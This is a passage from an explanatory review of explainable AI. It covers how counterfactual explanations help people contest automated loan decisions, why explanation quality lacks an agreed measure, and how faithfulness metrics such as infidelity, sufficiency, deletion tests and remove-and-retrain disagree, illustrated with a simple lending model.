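Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is an error in the data, such as an out-of-date record or someone else's missed payments. If the small lender's applicant has in fact missed no payments, the correct score is 4.5 − 0 − 4 = 0.5, and the lender should approve the loan. If only one of the two missed payments is an error, the score is −0.5 and the refusal stands. The applicant therefore needs to see the data and find out what the model would do with the corrected version. This argument assumes that the model is otherwise correct, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny that assumption.

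A counterfactual reveals an error in an applicant's records only if it happens to mention the incorrect information. An applicant wrongly recorded as having missed payments would notice the error if told "With no missed payments, you would have been approved", but not if told "With an income of 60, you would have been approved". Huang and Grote make the same point about a woman whose bank has recorded her debts wrongly, and conclude that the bank should simply ask applicants to check their records. The Court of Justice noted that the GDPR already guarantees that people can check their data, separately from the right to an explanation.

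Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Suppose the lender repeats its training procedure with different choices and gets 100 models that perform about equally well. For one applicant, 60 of them refuse the loan and 40 approve it. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random from this set has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about the applicant. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

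This does not mean that the refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because the lender may have used one of the 60 models that got it right. The disagreement proves only that there is an error somewhere among the models, just as a counterfactual proves only that there is one somewhere among similar applicants. The formula also doesn't account for whether the lender's model was in the majority. It gives 5% whether 5 of the 100 models refuse the loan or 95 do, but a refused applicant has a much better case when only 5 refuse. Even if all the models agree, they may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

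Disagreement between the models still matters because it means the outcome depended on an arbitrary choice, which a lender would find hard to defend. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that lenders report this disagreement to each applicant and sample the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise a lender could pick models that all agree with its decision.

The third kind is overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's features that would change the decision. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce early drafts. The small lender's applicant might show that they missed both payments while in hospital and have since returned to work. If more than 80% of people in that position repay, the lender should approve the loan, even though its model handled its two features correctly.

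Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the probabilities are accurate. But the proof works only when the decision threshold is 50%. Suppose 90 out of 100 applicants would repay, and the lender can't tell them apart. If it requires an 80% chance of repayment, it approves them all and is wrong about 10. New evidence then shows that 60 of them are certain to repay and the other 40 each have a 75% chance. The lender now refuses those 40, and is wrong about the 30 who would have repaid, compared with 10 wrong decisions before.

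The lender is still better off. Its threshold implies that one default costs as much as turning away four good customers, so 10 defaults cost more than 30 lost customers. The theorem holds if the lender weighs mistakes this way. A lender can therefore have good reason to consider more evidence even when this means refusing more people who would have repaid. It also has to allow for applicants submitting only evidence that helps them.

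All this could be expensive, because lenders would have to train extra models, answer queries and read whatever applicants send them. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate those decisions. They also argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence, because it lets them express their point of view and calls for companies to correct inaccurate data. They claim that a company offering only standard explanations isn't making an adequate effort to comply, which goes further than the Court of Justice has.

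### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is a weak basis for a challenge, but they set a lower standard for contesting a decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. Evidence of an error somewhere nearby might meet that standard. However, European borrowers can now get a human review just by asking for one, though they still need an argument to make during the review.

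Counterfactuals are most useful to people who suspect discrimination. A job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview had they been white may not need any other evidence, and they don't have to show that the model misjudged their ability. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so their argument doesn't count against this use.

In less direct cases, a person needs more than a counterfactual to challenge a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. A counterfactual could confirm that a better test result would have got Behm an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs helped show that it was irrelevant, but another applicant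 with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

Ordinary search methods are least likely to return counterfactuals that change a person's race or sex. A search for recourse keeps those attributes fixed, and a search for the smallest change may find a different one first. Huang and Grote imagine a candidate named Kenji who would have got the job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the second counterfactual even if the first is a smaller change.

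Checking each feature separately can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five such features, each with one alternative value, there are 31 combinations to check. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to report can easily leave out the damaging ones.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people change the inputs themselves and run the model a limited number of times. Behm could ask about the personality test, then about race, and ignore true but useless answers such as "With a PhD, you would have got the job." Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access so that people can test corrected data.

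The limit exists because answers can reveal private data or the model itself. If the small lender's answers included scores, an applicant who knew the formula was linear could work it out from three well-chosen queries, since it has only two weights and a constant. Answers of only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less, and larger models would take more queries. But applicants could pool their answers, so a limit for each person may not protect the lender.

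People may not know what to ask, either. Behm might not have realized that bipolar disorder could affect the test result. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law, the subject and earlier disputes to help people choose their queries. Needing case workers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals as a cheap explanation that anyone can use. Huang and Grote accept this but do not say how much cost is reasonable. They report no trial of the scheme, so nobody knows how many queries people would need or how often they would win.

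One of their cases suggests that a counterfactual can also help people work out what further evidence to look for. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his risk would have been low if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, which can lead to anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue may not apply to him. His diagnosis could be overruling evidence, and he can see from the counterfactual that it matters. The prediction could still be right, though, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

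## Why is there no agreed measure of explanation quality?

People want explanations of a loan refusal so that they can reapply, contest the decision or simply understand it. For any of these purposes, an explanation is harder to judge than a prediction. A lender can check a model's predictions against who repaid, but for most models nobody has an independent record of why the model made a decision, so there is nothing to check the explanation against.

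### Nothing to check against

The small lender is an exception because anyone can read its formula. For a large neural network, the only full account of an output is the calculation itself, which is far too long for a person to follow. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls this the ground-truth problem, where "ground truth" means a known correct answer. Counterfactual explanations partly avoid this problem, since one query to the model shows whether a counterfactual is valid. But the lender's applicant had three valid counterfactuals, and validity doesn't show which is best.

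Without a ground truth, even an odd explanation is hard to interpret. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the saliency map highlights the branch. Either the classifier relies on the branch, or it relies on the bird and the map is wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that a sensible map is just as ambiguous. If the map highlights the bird, the classifier may rely on the bird, or it may rely on the branch and the map is wrong.

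Researchers often respond by creating a ground truth. They generate data in which a known rule determines the label, train a model on the data and check whether the explanations match the rule. This works only if the model has learned that rule and not another one that gives the same answers. Other researchers ask people to mark the object in each image and check whether the explanation highlights it. An explanation that highlights the snow behind a wolf then scores badly even if the classifier relies on the snow. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) adds that using a single correct answer for each image rewards methods that return the same explanation for every model. Randomizing a network's weights is meant to expose this fault.

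Schuster and Boge suggest checking whether several methods give the same explanation in comparable circumstances. Agreement makes it less likely that the explanation is an accident of one method. Because methods can also agree on a wrong explanation, Schuster and Boge first require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases. They accept that this consistency isn't sufficient either, since an edge detector is consistent but explains nothing about a classifier.

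### Different people and purposes

Even if we knew a model's true reasons, we would still have to decide how much to report, and to whom. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) contrasts bedside medical decisions, where an explanation has to be quick to understand, with scientific work, where someone may spend hours on it. Experts may also prefer a longer explanation that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether the decision was ethical.

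Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a model. A lender may want its model to be fair but be unable to list every form of unfairness, so it can't test for each one directly. Explanation quality is hard to reduce to a formula because people want explanations most when they can't write down their requirements.

### Three levels of evaluation

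Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is. The table applies these levels to the small lender.

| Level | Example | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded: real users, real task | Loan officers use explanations to find mistaken refusals | High, because experts' time is expensive and experiments need careful design | The result may not hold for other users or tasks |
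| Human-grounded: people, simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the lender's decisions | Moderate, because participants need no special training | The simplified task may omit something important |
| Functionally grounded: no people | Software counts how many features a counterfactual changes | Low | The score may have little to do with what people need |

In application-grounded evaluation, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the software's explanations with ones that people write. Loan officers, for example, might find more mistakes with the software's explanation than with none, but fewer than with a short note from a colleague.

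One of their three human-grounded tasks is a forced choice, in which participants see two explanations and pick the better one. This is easy to run, but it measures what people like. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) warn in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations, correct or not, raise users' satisfaction.

In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. They have to predict that output even when it is wrong, so the task separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the model. Suppose they read that an applicant with two missed payments would have been approved with an income of 60. They can reasonably guess that the lender would also approve an applicant with two missed payments and an income of 65, but they can't tell that it would approve one with one missed payment and an income of 50. The same explanation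 can therefore score well or badly depending on which inputs the experimenter chooses.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see an explanation, an input and the model's output, and must work out what change would produce a different output. Participants given a counterfactual explanation can copy the answer from it, while those told that missed payments contributed −1.5 and income −1.0 can't work it out without knowing more about the model. A fair comparison would have to ask about an applicant other than the one in the explanation. Counterfactual simulatability, which researchers have also used to test language models' explanations, is closer to forward simulation despite its name, because the observer predicts the model's output on changed inputs.

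Some researchers prefer to evaluate explanations without human participants, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) collects their arguments. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalizes methods that show what the model is doing. Researchers can rarely replicate user studies, many of which rely on poorly paid online workers. Small changes in settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test.

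Doshi-Velez and Kim accept computed measures but think experiments with people should normally validate them first. For example, before researchers claim that their counterfactuals are better because they change fewer features, someone should have shown that changing fewer features helps people. They make exceptions for methods at an early stage and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

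Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose a way to identify which measures matter. Researchers would build a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the method's performance on the task in each cell. They could then use statistical analysis to find tasks with similar requirements and predict which methods would suit a new task. But each cell requires an experiment in a real application, so the table would be very expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest using cheaper human-grounded experiments to test guesses about which factors matter, such as time pressure or expertise.

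### Twelve properties and 41 groups of measures

Researchers have produced lists of properties that a good explanation should have, rather than one measure. A 2018 review by Guidotti and colleagues named three: interpretability, fidelity and accuracy. Nauta and colleagues identified twelve.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | It covers as much of the model's behaviour as possible |
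| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this output from others |
| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand, combined in simple ways |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format and organization are clear |
| Confidence | It includes accurate information about uncertainty |
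| Context | It suits the user's needs |
| Coherence | It fits what people already know and believe |
| Controllability | The user can influence or correct it |

Nauta and colleagues used this list to examine 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 22% included a user study, but under a quarter of those studies, or about one paper in 20 overall, involved experts in a real application. Most papers that measured quality numerically covered only one or two of the twelve properties. When they measured just one, it was often coherence, which doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true to the model.

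Dembinsky and colleagues searched for measures that software can compute without people. They found 362 publications that introduced such measures or variants of them, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eight of the groups come from a single publication each. They use seven properties, fewer than Nauta and colleagues, partly because they merge correctness and completeness into fidelity and leave out controllability, which others had measured only with users. Few measures have a threshold above which an explanation counts as good, and researchers don't agree on how to combine several scores into one.

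Search methods for counterfactuals also often optimize the same quantities that researchers later use to judge the results. A search that minimizes distance, for example, will do well on a test of distance. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being reliable once people optimize for it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) observes that search methods produce widely different counterfactuals when they optimize different measures. For the small lender's applicant, changing both income and missed payments can score better on proximity, while changing income alone scores better on sparsity, and the model does not determine which measure should count for more.

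### Complete or brief?

Nauta and colleagues suggest that completeness and compactness may be direct opposites. For applicants with at most two missed payments, a complete summary of the small lender's decisions needs three income thresholds: 40 with no missed payments, 50 with one and 60 with two. A shorter summary is that the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 50. This is wrong about people with no missed payments who earn between 40 and 50, and about people with two who earn between 50 and 60.

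Schuster and Boge discuss Søgaard's proposal to minimize a weighted sum of an explanation's error and its size. Suppose the short summary is wrong about 20% of applicants, and each threshold in an explanation adds w points to its score. The short summary then scores 20 + w and the complete one scores 3w, where lower is better. The short summary scores better when w is above 10, which means each threshold counts for more than being wrong about 10% of applicants. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose w. An auditor would probably set it low, while someone who wanted a rough idea of the lender's policy might set it high.

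Optimizing a single property can also produce useless explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that highlights the entire image. It includes everything relevant, but it isn't brief and probably isn't correct, because not every part of the image affects the output. A method that named the same concept for every image would be brief and perfectly consistent but wouldn't explain any particular output.

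### What researchers and practitioners do

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have been developing explanation methods before deciding what the methods are for and how to test them. To support this, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three major machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

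These percentages are based on what the papers claim, so they may include faithfulness tests that were done badly. The labels may also be wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, or 88%. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model had wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, about two-fifths of the user studies it counted would not exist.

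Nauta and colleagues' figure for user studies was 22%, but the two reviews covered different conferences, so the difference doesn't show that such studies have become rarer. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their procedure to the 2025 meetings of CVPR and ACL, two conferences that Nauta and colleagues had included, and found user studies in about 19% and 20% of the relevant papers. They note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which they did not examine.

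Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Of these, 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Only 12 had used a numerical measure of correctness, and four had run a user study. Eight had not checked correctness at all, including five who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations. Yet 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, so at least seven people found an explanation method helpful without knowing how to check its quality.

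The survey is small, and about 70% of the respondents worked in academia, so it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. They conclude that practitioners ignore numerical measures because nobody has shown that these measures matter for their work. That is plausible, but the survey did not ask respondents why they hadn't used the measures.

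### Validating a measure for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", in which researchers would use computed measures only after showing that the measures predict how well people perform a specific task. Researchers would also test separately for each task whether a property such as sparsity is desirable.

Suppose the small lender wants explanations that help loan officers find mistaken refusals. Researchers could give officers explanations of varying sparsity and count how many mistakes they find. If officers find more mistakes with sparser explanations, the researchers could use sparsity to compare new methods for this task without repeating the experiment each time. They would need another experiment before using sparsity to choose explanations for applicants who want to reapply.

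This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition, but stricter, because each measure needs validation for a particular task. Moshkovitz and colleagues present it as a cheaper supplement to experiments with people. They acknowledge that it doesn't fully solve the problem of connecting explanations to what happens inside the model. For example, loan officers might find the most mistakes if the software showed them the applicant's records, even though the records explain nothing about the model. Goodhart's law also applies. Sparsity might predict officers' performance for existing methods but stop doing so once developers design new methods to maximize it.

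Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss objections to putting definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. One is that many current methods are so flawed that building a theory on them would waste time. They reply that the groundwork they want consists of clear goals and tests, which would also apply to future methods. Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They agree that new methods can help quickly, but expect clearer foundations to save more effort in the long run.

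The remaining objection is that researchers could reach agreement by experimenting with methods, as they did in deep learning, where successful techniques came before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see they were making progress because their models' predictions became more accurate on shared benchmarks. Researchers working on explanations have no comparable measure. This is a good reply, but it also makes a single shared benchmark look attractive. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a universal benchmark for tests with people because tasks differ too much, yet their list of open problems includes finding an equivalent of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that became a standard test for image classifiers.

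### Should there be one measure?

*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues for standardization. When every paper uses different measures, nobody can compare the results, and researchers can adjust a measure's settings until their own method scores best. Regulators also need a way to decide whether a company's explanations meet legal requirements. If the small lender could choose its own measure, it could report proximity when its counterfactuals were close and sparsity when they weren't.

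Schuster and Boge defend pluralism, the view that different explanations of the same output can each be best for a different purpose. A developer looking for faults needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one prediction, so a single ranking of all explanations would be wrong for at least one of them. A universal score would also give every developer the same target to optimize, which would make Goodhart's law a bigger problem.

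The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Seth and Sankarapu want separate benchmarks for sectors such as healthcare and finance, and pluralists can still say an explanation is bad for a given purpose. Nauta and colleagues propose minimum standards and a profile of scores on several properties, so users can see what a method sacrifices. For counterfactuals, a minimum standard could require lenders to check validity and disclose how they measure distance, without prescribing one measure for every purpose.

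A minimum standard for explanations in general would be harder to write. Dembinsky and colleagues consider fidelity the foundation of any evaluation, because an explanation that doesn't have to be true to the model could be completely arbitrary. But 18 of their 41 groups of measures assess fidelity directly, and researchers have not agreed on any of them.

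## How can faithfulness to the model be measured?

Functionally grounded tests of faithfulness compare an explanation with the outputs of the model it explains. A counterfactual specifies what output the model should give for a changed input, so one query shows whether it is valid. An attribution doesn't specify an output, so researchers first have to decide how the model should behave if the attribution is right. Most of their tests alter or remove features and check whether the output changes as expected.

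### Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change. If f is the model, x the input, I a random change subtracted from the input and φ the list of attributions, then

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

φ · I is the sum of each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature. The part in square brackets is the actual change in the model's output. Infidelity is 0 when the attribution predicts every change exactly, so lower is better.

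The small lender's gradients, 0.1 for income and −1 for missed payments, have an infidelity of 0 because the model is linear. The refused applicant's Shapley values, −1.0 for income and −1.5 for missed payments, have a very high infidelity. If income falls by 10, the score falls by 1, but the formula multiplies the change by the Shapley value and predicts a rise of 10. It treats each attribution as a rate per unit, whereas a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average applicant's. Dividing each Shapley value by the applicant's difference from the average on that feature recovers the gradients, which have an infidelity of 0. Infidelity can therefore be high because the formula interprets the attributions differently from the method that produced them.

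Other measures need only a rationale, which is a set of features that an explanation singles out as important. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They also proposed two measures of faithfulness. If f is now the probability the model gives to its original answer, then

sufficiency = f(full text) − f(rationale alone)

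comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the rationale)

If the rationale is enough to support the answer, the probability barely falls when the model is given only the rationale, so a low sufficiency score is good. If the answer depends on the rationale, removing the rationale lowers the probability a lot, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues use its top-ranked words as the rationale. The result depends on how many words they take, so they average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

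### When the measures conflict

Suppose a text consists of three words, A, B and C, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95. One explanation picks out A and another picks out B.

| Rationale | Probability with the rationale alone | Probability without the rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
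| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

A scores better than B on sufficiency because it is stronger evidence by itself. B scores better on comprehensiveness because A and C can't make up for its absence, while B and C together almost make up for the absence of A.

Infidelity doesn't settle which attribution is most faithful, because it depends on which changes the tester makes. If each change deletes one word, the attribution with an infidelity of 0 gives 0.05 to A and 0.25 to B. If each change deletes two words, deleting B and C lowers the probability by 0.35, and deleting A and C lowers it by 0.65, so the attribution with an infidelity of 0 must give A 0.30 more than B.

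The same conflict occurs with real texts. DeYoung and colleagues compared gradients with attention weights, which some networks calculate to set how much each word counts. Gradients scored better for comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention weights scored better for sufficiency on five. Attention weights also more closely matched the passages people had marked on six datasets. That suggests people would find them convincing, which is different from being faithful to the model.

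However, the two measures agreed on the winner for every dataset, with LIME first on six and gradients first on the seventh. LIME may be more faithful, but it also has an advantage because it builds its explanations by deleting words and observing the output, which is also how the measures work. Li, Du and colleagues suggest in *M4*, a 2023 benchmark, that this overlap helps explain LIME's high scores on similar tests.

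### Deletion tests

For images, researchers often use a deletion test. The software deletes pixels one at a time or in small blocks, starting with those the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's probability after each step. The score is the average drop from the original probability, and a larger drop is better. The software can also start with the lowest-ranked pixels, in which case a smaller drop is better. To delete a pixel, the software replaces its colour with another, such as the average colour or a random one.

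The main objection is that these images are unlike any in the model's training data. A model may do badly on a photograph full of grey dots, whichever pixels the dots replace, because it wasn't trained on such photographs. Tabular data has the same problem. The small lender's average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, so replacing a missed-payment count with the average creates an applicant who can't exist.

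In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, which reduced a network's classification accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

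### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove-and-retrain. They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered training images. They then measure its accuracy on the altered test images and repeat the process for larger shares. If the highest-ranked pixels are the informative ones, accuracy should fall further than it does with randomly chosen pixels.

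The idea was tested on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried any information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features had been removed.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal on three collections of photographs. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the attributions for 15 noisy copies of each image, did much better.

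But retraining produces a different model from the one that needs explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the small lender's records also include tax paid, which closely tracks income, but its model uses only income and missed payments. A model retrained without income can use tax paid instead, so accuracy hardly changes and a correct attribution that ranks income highly scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues suggest removing more features and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone. For the lender, accuracy would drop when tax paid was also removed, even though the original model never used it.

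Attributions can also score better on the test for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant that tries to reduce the side effects of removing pixels. Some of these improvements were very small.

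Song and colleagues found that the test favours maps that remove solid blocks. A network can often infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing region. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate. This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, because Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

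### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid deletion by creating a ground truth. Li and colleagues painted small patches onto some images and changed those images' labels, so that a network could get the labels right only by using the patches. An attribution for such an image should highlight the patch. On one network, three attribution methods all scored at least 0.998 out of 1, while random attributions scored 0.078. The test can identify a useless method but can't rank the three that passed. *XAI-Units* (2025) uses networks that its developers wrote by hand, so they don't have to assume that a network learned the intended rule in training. They don't claim that it ranks methods definitively either.

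A method that misses the patch has clearly failed, but finding it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because in an ordinary photograph the model may combine many faint cues that the method might miss. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to create correct saliency maps using the kind of images found in tests of human visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't carry over to more complex ones.

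### How much do the measures disagree?

Tomsett and colleagues then tested the measures themselves, using one network that sorted small photographs into ten classes. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. When they deleted the highest-ranked pixels first, gradient × input ranked first if they filled the deleted pixels with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they used a random colour. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector among the best and gradient × input last.

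Tomsett and colleagues also ranked the methods separately on each of the 10,000 test images and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if all the rankings are the same and 0 if they agree no more than chance. The highest value was 0.48, well below the 0.65 that researchers often require, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether its map of a particular image is faithful. The measures may not be the only cause of the disagreement, since different methods could really be more faithful on different images. Tomsett and colleagues also stress that results from one network show only that the measures can be unreliable.

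Li and colleagues studied a wider range of models, with nine image networks and five language models. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Grad-CAM highlights regions using activity deep inside the network, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The "order gap" is the difference between the results of deleting the highest-ranked pixels first and deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first. "Consensus" compares an attribution with the average attribution for several different networks.

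| Method | Highest-ranked first (higher is better) | Order gap (higher is better) | Consensus (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 |
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 |

Each real method ranks first on at least one measure. In the first column, random deletion does almost as well as Grad-CAM, as one would expect if unusual images disrupt the network's output whichever pixels are missing. The order gap subtracts most of that shared effect, and random deletion's score drops to almost 0.

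Across all the networks and methods, the order gap, consensus and infidelity agreed moderately, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in absolute value. Scores from deleting the highest-ranked pixels first had almost no correlation with consensus or infidelity. The moderate agreement is hard to interpret, because consensus gives a low score to a faithful attribution if the network works differently from the others.

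Li and colleagues also average their measures into one score, and *DeepFaith* (2025) combines ten measures into a single target for training an explanation method, as a substitute for the missing ground truth. Any such average implies a choice of weights, which can change the ranking. In the three-word example, A scores higher if sufficiency and comprehensiveness have equal weight, but B scores higher if comprehensiveness has more than one and a half times the weight of sufficiency.

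In the largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 attribution methods. They tested whether the measures of each property ranked a method more consistently than chance. For three methods related to SHAP, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases on images. For four others, including gradient × input, they agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. The true level of agreement may be higher, because some properties had only a few measures, and a sample that small can easily miss it. Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures and reporting both a method's average rank and how widely its ranks vary.

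*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) likewise found that the ranking of eight methods can change with the test settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 32 datasets to test LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes one feature at a time. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the data, and more accurate models didn't always have better explanations. A lender therefore can't show that its explanations are good by comparing their scores with those from another lender's data.

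### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is not error. They rewrite eight measures in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the original input and s is the model's score for the output being explained. Designing a measure requires three choices: ν, which determines the altered inputs x′ to compare with x; ℓ, the rule for assessing the model's response to each x′; and A, the method for combining the assessments into one number. The table shows five of the eight measures.

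| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly changed inputs | Squared error of the predicted change (smaller is better) | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The drop in score, paired with the replaced features' total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Drop in score (larger is better) | None needed |
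| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in score (smaller is better) | None needed |
| Deletion, highest-ranked first | Inputs missing more and more top features | Drop in score (larger is better) | Average |

Each rewritten measure must rank every pair of explanations as the original does. The form doesn't cover remove-and-retrain, which changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a four-feature model and three attributions for one of its outputs. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't peculiar.

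They then consider three reasons why measures of the same thing might disagree. People may have rival ideas of what the concept means, as they do with fairness. They may share a concept but fill in the details differently. Or they may be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. Shanklin and colleagues think the second reason best explains the disagreement about faithfulness. All eight measures judge an explanation by the model's outputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. And because the rewritten versions match the originals exactly, the measures differ in what they define as faithful, rather than in how well they measure an agreed quantity.

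The first step of this argument is weaker than it looks. The functional covers only measures that compare outputs, so the eight measures were bound to share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the network's internal calculation could reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues mention this competing view and limit their conclusion to measures for attributions and rationales.

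Shanklin and colleagues make another argument that doesn't depend on their choice of measures. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and rationales and attributions can each be read in several ways. An explanation that picks out the word A could mean that A is enough to support the answer, or that the answer depends on A. A comes closer than B to being enough, but the answer depends more on B. An attribution could be a prediction of exact changes, a ranking, or a way of selecting the top few features. They conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified", and that the missing details have to come from the explanation's purpose.

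### Reasons for refusing credit

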